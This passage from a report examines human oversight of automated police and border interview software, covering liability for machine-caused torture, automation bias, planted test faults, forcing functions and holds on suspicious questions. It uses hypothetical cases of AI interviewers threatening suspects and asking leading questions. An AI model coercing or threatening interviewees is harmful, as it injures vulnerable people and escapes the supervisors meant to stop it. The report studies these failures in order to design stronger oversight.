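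In armed conflict, the Geneva Conventions add duties. Hackett and Comninos, who work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), set out in November 2025 how these apply to AI in detention. In the ICRC's view, humans must make the legal determinations, even when they use a machine's recommendation, because humans and the states or armed groups they represent bear the legal obligations. A decision to intern a civilian must also be specific to that person, who must be able to challenge it. Challenging it is difficult if the officer can't see how the software reached its recommendation and the authorities also keep some of their reasons secret.

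Hackett and Comninos discuss detention rather than interrogation, but their argument matters for a supervisor who approves an interview report that leads to internment. If she adopts the recommendation without considering the person's case, she does not seem to have made the determination herself.

### Would anyone be liable for torture by a machine?

In 1983 the CIA had a computer program question an alleged agent, who, by the agency's account, could end the session with the "off" switch. McAllister (2017), in *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, warns that detainees would not have that option with future machine interrogators. She also argues that autonomous machines could leave nobody liable for torture.

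The Convention defines torture as severe pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts for a purpose such as obtaining a confession, with at least the consent or acquiescence of an official. If a machine caused such suffering without being told to, it might be incapable of intending it, and the official might have intended only an ordinary interview. McAllister also sees a danger in people coming to believe that machines do have intentions, because officials could then blame a "rogue" machine.

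She points out that US government lawyers have exploited the word "intentionally" before. In the "torture memos" of 2002 to 2007, they argued that an interrogator lacked the necessary intent unless inflicting severe pain was his precise objective.

The gap is narrower than McAllister's argument suggests. An official who sets software to terrify a prisoner intends the suffering, and the software is his instrument, much as a dog would be. The case is harder when an official doesn't want the suffering but knows it may happen. McAllister herself cites a ruling by the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal that someone who orders an act while aware of a substantial likelihood of a crime accepts that crime. A commander who orders more interviews after learning that the software threatens detainees could be liable on this basis, but one who had no warning probably would not be.

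Command responsibility is of limited help here. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures. McAllister thinks "forces" could include robots, but she doubts that commanders can foresee what complex software will do. A more basic problem is that the rule requires a crime by someone else, and software without intentions may be unable to commit one. The Court also deals only with the gravest international crimes, so it would hardly ever hear a case about a single police interview in peacetime.

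State responsibility is much broader than individual criminal liability. A state is responsible for how its police and soldiers use machines, and it can breach its duties to prevent ill-treatment and review its interrogation methods even if no individual is guilty of torture. The victim would then have a claim against the government, but might not see anyone convicted.

The most troubling word in the definition for supervisors is "acquiescence". When the United States ratified the Convention, it stated its understanding that an official acquiesces only if she was aware of the torture beforehand and then breached a legal responsibility to intervene. A live supervisor who heard the software begin to threaten a prisoner and let it carry on could fit that description. On this reading, she is at greater risk of prosecution than a supervisor who wasn't listening and could say that she didn't know.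 Some US courts have treated wilful blindness as awareness, which might cover a supervisor who chose not to look, but probably not one who missed the threat because she had eight interviews to follow.

McAllister proposes an additional protocol to the Convention that would judge conduct rather than intent, cover the threat implied by a robot's presence, and require states to reconsider the protocol as technology advances. States have not adopted one. Judging conduct alone could also mean treating an official as a torturer when their software malfunctioned without warning. The Geneva Conventions have a less drastic rule, which forbids any form of coercion to obtain information from prisoners of war, whether or not the coercion amounts to torture.

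### Could a duty to supervise do harm?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress officials' discretion, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the policies nevertheless make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of the software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision.

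The evidence for the first half of this argument is strong for credibility scores and long spells of monitoring, but weaker where supervisors have independent information, as the Allegheny hotline workers did. The second half is harder to test because we would need to know whether an agency would have rejected the tool if nobody had promised to supervise it. The Home Office has defended its asylum summaries by pointing to its caseworkers, but this doesn't prove that it would otherwise have dropped the summaries.

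Defenders of supervision can reply that it is only one safeguard among several. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include standards for accuracy and data. A supervisor who catches one in five of the remaining faults is worth having, even if she would be inadequate as the only protection. But if developers tolerate more errors because a person will check the output, and that person checks less because the developers have tested it, the two safeguards may be little better than one.

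Another reply is to put the duty on the agency, which chooses the software, the workload and the supervisor's training, and so can fix problems that she can't. Green largely agrees. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to democratic review. Article 26 is a step in this direction, but it requires only that supervisors be competent, not proof that they catch problems.

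Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens to the supervisor after a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This can happen even if the person had little control over the system.

The aftermath of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her argument. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at her phone, so the blame wasn't entirely misplaced. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against complacency in its drivers.

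McAllister fears that nobody will be held liable, while Elish fears that the wrong person will be. Both could happen after the same interrogation if the agency disciplines the supervisor but nobody investigates the managers who set her workload or the company that built the software. The EDPS warns that adding a human should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

### Sixty reports in an hour

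Suppose a police officer approves 60 automated interview reports in an hour and changes none of them. Each report covers a 40-minute interview and contains a summary and a credibility score. For some suspects, her approval leads directly to detention.

At one minute per report and the reading speed used earlier, 240 words a minute, she could read about 4% of each transcript. Reading all 60 would take 25 hours. Her approvals might still all be right. The chance that all 60 reports are sound is 89% if one report in 500 is faulty, but under 5% if one in 20 is. Even if every approval was right, spending one minute on a report wouldn't count as examining it. That would change if she had read the transcripts earlier in the week and was only entering her decisions, so an investigator would need to know what she opened before that hour.

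Assume that she had not, and that all the rules are in force.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Do the 60 approvals show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The software's provider | No, if the system let her understand and reject the reports |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The police force | Possibly, if it gave her too little time or training |
| EU directive on police data | The state and the police force | Probably, for the detentions, unless a law authorised automated decisions with safeguards |
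| UK Act of 2025 | The police force | Only if it omitted the safeguards, or used sensitive data without the necessary legal basis or consent |
| Convention against Torture | The state | Not by themselves |

Software that produced only neutral summaries, with no credibility score, might not be high-risk, in which case neither article of the AI Act would apply. The data protection rules could still apply, because they depend on what the force does to the suspect. But if a report only went into a file, its effect on the suspect might be too slight for those rules to apply.

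Suppose that in one of the 60 interviews the software threatened to have a suspect's children taken away, and he confessed. The officer didn't see the threat, so she probably didn't acquiesce in it. The state could still have breached its duty to prevent ill-treatment. A court might also exclude the confession, but only if someone believes the suspect or reads the transcript, and his lawyer has the best reason to read it.

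If the threat comes to light, investigators will see from the record that the officer approved the report after about a minute. She may deserve some of the blame, particularly if she could have refused the workload or asked for more time. To find out how much, investigators would also need the force's staffing plan, the targets it set and any complaints she had made about them, none of which are in a log of her clicks.

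## Designing supervision that leads to intervention

An agency can strengthen every step between a fault and its correction, but the evidence for the measures is uneven. Airports have tested some on hundreds of working baggage screeners, and psychologists have tested others in the laboratory. Support for written stopping rules and automatic suspension comes mostly from recommendations and the failures described earlier. The trials concern baggage screening, medicine and other kinds of automated advice, so their results may apply only partly to supervised interviews.

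### Summaries that link to the recording

A supervisor needs the full recording and transcript, because a summary can hide the leading question that produced an answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for similar reasons that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

A supervisor with seven minutes per interview won't search a 40-minute recording to check every claim in its summary. If each sentence of the summary links to the passage it came from, she can click and listen, so checking whether a witness said "knife" or "wife" takes seconds. The Home Office's pilot summaries didn't have these links.

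The case for links rests on research about effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which reports five experiments with 731 people, proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link should make checking that easy when the software has invented a detail.

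Links from the summary to the transcript don't help the supervisor find omissions, because an omitted statement has no link. They may also draw her attention away from the passages that the summary leaves out. The software could shade every part of the transcript that the summary doesn't draw on, so that she can skim those parts for omitted statements such as "I'm not sure, it was dark". The agency also has to store the full recordings securely, and some will contain the worst moments of people's lives.

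### Fewer interviews and shorter watches

The surest way to help a live supervisor notice faults is to give her fewer interviews. In the earlier example, a supervisor watching eight simultaneous interviews without alerts noticed 7.5% of brief faults. She would notice 30% with two interviews and 60% with one. But smaller loads require more staff. An agency running 64 interviews at once needs 8 supervisors if each watches eight interviews and 32 if each watches two, which may cancel the savings that made the software attractive.

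Limiting how long each person watches is cheaper. EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month test of longer sessions at an international airport. In a room away from the checkpoint, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. The first group's sessions averaged 35 minutes.

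Screeners' detection rate held steady when the workload was low or average. When bags came quickly, screeners sped up and missed more as the session went on. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier airport study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Buser and colleagues suggest regulators consider allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. A time limit therefore seems to matter most when the workload is high, and a supervisor with few interviews to follow could probably watch for longer.

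Differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in detection, while time spent watching, workload, date and hour of the day together explained 1.8%. An agency might therefore gain more from choosing and training its supervisors well than from perfecting the rota.

Reviewers of finished interviews may need rotation less than supervisors of live ones. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that people reading mammograms mostly got better as a session went on. One likely reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen as long as the reader wants. A transcript also stays available, unlike a question spoken in a live interview.

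Changing supervisors during an interview also creates a problem that changing airport screeners doesn't. A screener can judge each suitcase on its own, but a new supervisor doesn't know that the witness said in the fourth minute that the robbers came on foot. The agency should change supervisors between interviews or during a break, with time for a handover.

### Planting faults, as airports plant bombs

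Because real threats are rare, airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was inserted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback and lets airports measure how many inserted threats screeners catch.

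An agency that wants to use seeded faults needs to know whether people who catch them also catch real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examined about 1.2 million planted threat images seen by 728 screeners over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the planted images were also more likely to catch the smuggled items.

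*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that screeners caught 79.5% in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted targets, so the planted-target scores still overstated their performance. The comparison also doesn't show that planting improved anyone's performance, since every screener at the airport saw planted targets. The best evidence that planting helps is the laboratory work described earlier, where planted targets helped people to the extent that they resembled the real ones.

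Realistic test cases are hard to make even when they are only still images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the screeners judged 34% of them flawed or implausible. In some, the threat passed through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it.

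These flaws had only a small effect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 other screeners and found that planted items at an odd angle to the rest of the luggage were 6.5 percentage points easier to spot. Because about one image in six had this flaw, removing it would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

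If a tester writes the planted leading questions in her own style, they may stand out from the software's prose, and supervisors will learn to recognise her writing. Reusing faults that the software made during development would be safer. The collection of reused faults should cover every important type.

Planted images also become less useful with time. Screeners at the airport caught more of them over the four years, which made it harder to tell good screeners from mediocre ones. A minimally reliable score required 92 planted images per screener at the start and 205 by the end. Buser suggests replacing about a tenth of the images every year, but this airport already replaced at least that many.

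### Making up one's mind before seeing the score

Cognitive forcing functions are measures meant to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. Medicine has long used them in the form of checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. One group of participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

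The 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from pictures of meals, then choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. For comparison, some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and others worked without the AI.

| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
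| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. Even with forcing, people did much worse in these cases than people who had no AI. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of substitute, the drop from 30% to 26% wasn't statistically significant.

Forcing barely changed accuracy over all the questions because people rejected more bad advice but also a little more good advice. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the overall figures in the table imply that people chose correctly in about 72% of those cases with a plain explanation and 67% with forcing. An agency would want forcing if following a wrong score does far more harm than ignoring a right one, as it may when the score leads to detention.

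Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited disproportionately. *AI Watchdog* reports more discouraging results from a later experiment in a setting closer to policing, in which 373 participants made decisions about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption from forcing measures may add to people's mental load and make their work worse.

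Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three designs. For credibility scores, though, one reason to avoid a button for requesting the score is that most people who asked for a prediction in the lie-detection experiment followed it. The system can instead require a supervisor to record her own view before the score appears, which also gives the agency a record of how often the score changed her mind.

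A supervisor needs time to form her first opinion of a report. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, time pressure increased the influence of the advice on people's final judgements. If a supervisor has one minute per report, she will probably type a hasty opinion and then abandon it.

When the software cannot give a reliable score, it should at least display a message to that effect instead of just hiding the score. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some AI predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, meaning they missed more conditions that were present. People may take a missing score to mean that nothing is wrong.

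Explanations do not always improve supervision. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. A credibility score with the note "hesitated before answering" could persuade a supervisor in the same way, even though honest people hesitate too. An explanation is more useful if it points to something the supervisor can check, such as a contradiction between two answers.

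General warnings did little in the flight simulator and hiring experiments. Practice on real failures is more promising. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. Trainee supervisors could work through the software's own mistakes, such as an invented hair colour or a missing expression of doubt. Someone would have to collect these mistakes for each new version, because an updated model may fail differently.

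### Making it easier to stop

Many appropriate adults seem to have known their duties but not when to act. A written rule can specify that in advance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends clear guidelines on whether and when to intervene. For an interrogation, a rule might require a pause when the software repeats an accusation for the third time after a denial, and require the supervisor to end the interview if the software makes a threat.

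The supervisor then applies a rule the agency has already agreed to, which is less awkward than telling a detective that his interview is no good. Surrey's 12-hour limit for holding children may have worked partly for that reason. But no list of reasons for stopping an interview will cover everything that software can output, so supervisors should also be free to stop one for other reasons.

Supervisors should be able to pause an interview without explaining why. Spain's extra report and ICE's second sign-off make it less work to agree with the machine than to disagree. An agency could reverse this by letting supervisors pause with one click and asking for a written reason only when they continue after a warning. Asking for a short reason is justified when a supervisor discards a finished interview, because the agency may lose evidence and the interviewee may have to go through the questions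 again. Another supervisor should be able to review that reason.

Managers can undo well-designed supervision. The EDPS reports that staff in Poland's job centres had the power to override the profiling software, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, many employees issued automated debt notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their targets rewarded volume. An agency that judges interrogation supervisors by how many interviews they approve per hour gives them the same incentive.

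Protection from blame needs limits, since a supervisor who approves 60 reports in an hour should face consequences. The evidence on accountability is mixed. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulator study in which people held responsible for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, whereas Mosier and her colleagues found no significant effect on pilots. A reasonable compromise is to hold supervisors responsible for how they examined an interview, but never for delaying or weakening a case by stopping one. After a serious miss, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the supervisor had so many alerts to handle before asking why she overlooked one.

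Supervisors should also work for a different manager from the investigators who want the statement. Otherwise they may behave like the interview managers who advised the police and never filled the gaps left by appropriate adults. The EDPS describes a system in which two reviewers judge the case at the same time without knowing each other's decision, so neither can leave the job to the other. This costs twice as much, so an agency might reserve it for interviews that could lead to detention. Independent reviewers will know less about the case, however, so they need access to the file to catch a question about a car that never existed.

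### Holding a question until someone approves it

An alert often arrives too late, because the witness has already heard the question by the time the supervisor reads the alert. But the software composes each question as text before it speaks or displays it. A second program could check that text and hold back any suspicious question until a supervisor approves it, so that the question isn't asked if she does nothing.

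Regular stops are common in other uses of AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An automated interviewer could also pause after each topic, though nothing would be wrong at most of those pauses.

The arrangement is workable only if there are few false alarms. A supervisor overseeing eight simultaneous 40-minute interviews, with 60 questions each, is responsible for 480 questions. If the checking program wrongly holds 2% of sound questions, she has to review about ten, which takes five minutes at 30 seconds each. If it holds 10%, she has to review 48, which takes 24 of the 40 minutes, while the eight interviewees wait through uncomfortable silences.

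A supervisor who often has to approve held questions may start doing so by reflex, as Anthropic's testers may have done with dangerous commands. Holds should therefore be rare, and each should display the question, the answers that led up to it and the rule it may break. If nobody responds within a few minutes, the software should end the session and hand over to a person. It shouldn't resume by itself, and an unanswered alert shouldn't keep a suspect in custody longer.

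The interviewee should be able to stop the interview too. A witness knows whether she has misunderstood a question or needs a break, and software may not detect either. A large pause button that calls a human costs very little to add. The software must not argue with a request to pause or treat it as a sign of deception. It should also remind the interviewee at intervals that she can pause, much as appropriate adults reminded suspects during the pandemic that they could interrupt for legal advice.

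Many people who need the button won't press it. A suspect may think that stopping looks guilty, and a tired child may want to get it over with. A witness whose memory is changing has no way of knowing that it is. The button is a useful addition to the supervisor's own power to stop the questioning, and people should also be able to read the summary afterwards and report errors. The EDPS recommends such feedback channels, including anonymous ones, because the people affected see failures that developers and auditors miss.

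### Which step to improve first

An agency with a limited budget can use the five-step formula to compare measures. Assume that a fault has a 0.9 chance of being visible to the supervisor, that she notices 0.6 of the visible ones, judges 0.7 of those correctly, acts on 0.5 and is in time for 0.8:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15

She corrects about 15% of faults. Raising one step at a time to 0.9, or to 1 for the step already at 0.9, gives these results.

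| Step improved | Change | Faults corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15% |
| Shown | 0.9 to 1 | 17% |
| Noticed | 0.6 to 0.9 | 23% |
| Judged a fault | 0.7 to 0.9 | 19% |
| Acted on | 0.5 to 0.9 | 27% |
| In time | 0.8 to 0.9 | 17% |

Acting is the best single step to improve here because it is the weakest and has the most room for improvement. Raising a step from p to p′ multiplies the overall probability by p′ ÷ p. If the agency can afford only a ten-point gain, the choice of step depends on cost, because the gain would bring the overall probability to between 17% and 18% at any step. A rule that allows pauses without paperwork costs less than new supervisors. Raising both noticing and acting to 0.9 would bring the overall probability to 41%.

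These numbers are assumptions, and the steps aren't independent in practice. Supervisors who pay closer attention notice subtler faults, which are harder to judge. The formula also ignores needless stops, so a measure that made supervisors pause every interview would score very well in the table even though it would halt interviewing.

### How to test a supervisor

Seeded faults can replace the assumptions with measurements. If a supervisor catches 32 of 40 planted faults, her measured detection rate is 80%. The usual 95% margin for a share p measured on n faults is

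1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a supervisor scores 80% on 40 faults, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so her true rate is probably between 68% and 92%. If the agency requires at least 70%, she hasn't yet shown that she meets the standard. With 100 faults, the margin would be 8 points. Halving any margin takes four times as many faults.

Comparing supervisors with each other is harder still. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. They needed about 100 plants per person to reach 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula that fitted their data, 0.8 requires about 170 plants per person and 0.9 about 390.

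An airport screener sees 40 to 100 planted tests within months. Someone who reads 17 transcripts a day, 3% of them planted, sees a planted one about every two days, so seeing 40 takes nearly 80 working days and seeing 100 takes almost 200. The agency could plant more, but people catch a larger share of faults when faults are common, so the score would overstate how many the reader catches in ordinary work.

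Pooling the results to assess the whole arrangement is more realistic. If 20 supervisors each receive 40 planted faults, the margin of error around their combined rate shrinks to about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person's results tend to be similar. The agency can use the pooled figure to judge whether its workload, screens and rules are working, but not to rank the staff.

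The most serious faults need a separate score. A supervisor who catches all ten planted threats may still be far from perfect, because someone with a true detection rate of 74% would catch all ten about one time in 20. The test also has to include interviews that look odd but are sound. Otherwise a supervisor who stopped every interview would get full marks, and the test would be no better than an override rate at distinguishing her from a good reviewer.

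A test can also show which step is failing. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, establishes the right answer independently, introduces one known error, and compares results under neutral instructions with results under an explicit instruction to audit. Agencies could test supervisors under both conditions. If supervisors find the faults only when told to look for them, they have the skill, and the problem lies in their routine or workload. If they report afterwards that they noticed a fault and let it go, the agency should look at its rules and managers.

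Testers must never plant a fault in a live interview with a real witness or suspect. A planted leading question could create a false memory, and a planted threat still threatens the person who hears it. In airport tests, the false bomb exists only on the screen, and the screener can check the bag again without it, but repeating an interview can't undo a change to someone's memory. Agencies should use recordings made with actors or informed volunteers and play them to supervisors as if they were live. They must also keep these recordings out of real case files, so that a planted confession the supervisor misses can't reach a prosecutor.

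Supervisors should know that some interviews are planted, but not which ones. The airport's screeners knew that plants measured their performance. Planted interviews also take attention away from real people, which is another reason to keep the share of planted interviews small.

### Audit, narrower use or no use

If supervisors catch few faults even in a well-designed system, as Green would expect, an agency could stop reviewing every case and audit the software instead. Audits are especially good at finding recurring faults. If 1% of interviews contain a certain fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such interview. Auditors who recognised the fault only 60% of the time would still have an 84% chance of finding it. Reading 300 transcripts takes about 125 hours, compared with more than 4,000 for 10,000 transcripts.

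Auditing a sample of past interviews can expose patterns that no single transcript reveals, such as harsher questions for travellers from certain countries. Fixing one problem found this way can improve every later interview. But an audit comes too late for the people already interviewed, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out that those outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

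That works only if the software can tell which interviews are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference. The second system may have needed less review because it was better at identifying its own weak cases.

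Preventing faults may achieve more than catching them. With 50 faulty interviews in 1,000 and the 15% correction rate from the worked example, about 42 faulty interviews go uncorrected. The best single improvement to supervision would reduce that to 36. Halving the number of faulty interviews without changing supervision would reduce it to 21. To match that through supervision alone, the agency would have to raise the probability of success at each of the five steps to almost 0.9.

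One way to reduce faults is to narrow the software's use. An agency could limit automated interviewers to taking first accounts from willing witnesses, using neutral questions that someone has approved word for word. The experiment with ChatCharlie supports roughly this kind of use. The agency could also leave out credibility scores, which a supervisor usually can't check, and keep humans in charge of questioning suspects. The drawback is that a fixed script can't follow up an unexpected answer, so a detective would still have to conduct a full interview later.

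Some tools shouldn't be used, however well people supervise them. The EDPS takes this view of systems that violate fundamental rights, and would also reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. A credibility score with no demonstrated accuracy in real interrogations is a strong candidate for rejection too, since a supervisor can't make a score useful if it contains little information.

For other systems, the agency can make permission to use them depend on a test. Civil aviation authorities allowed the hour-long screening sessions on the condition that the researchers monitor detection regularly and stop immediately if security was at risk. An agency using automated interviewers could set minimum detection rates and maximum false alarm rates before it sees any results, and suspend the software if its supervisors don't meet them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives a hospital example in which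 a radiologist can override one result, a committee can restrict the software to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. In policing, the power to suspend should belong to someone whose cases don't depend on the interviews.

Refusing to use the software also harms people if the alternative is worse. Human interviewers ask leading questions too, and a witness who waits a week for an officer will have forgotten details that an early neutral interview could have preserved. The agency should therefore test supervisors of human interviewers with the same planted faults and count how many faults reach the interviewee under each arrangement. When officers are available and the interviewee is a suspect in custody, waiting for a human does less harm, so a failed test should be enough reason not to use the software.
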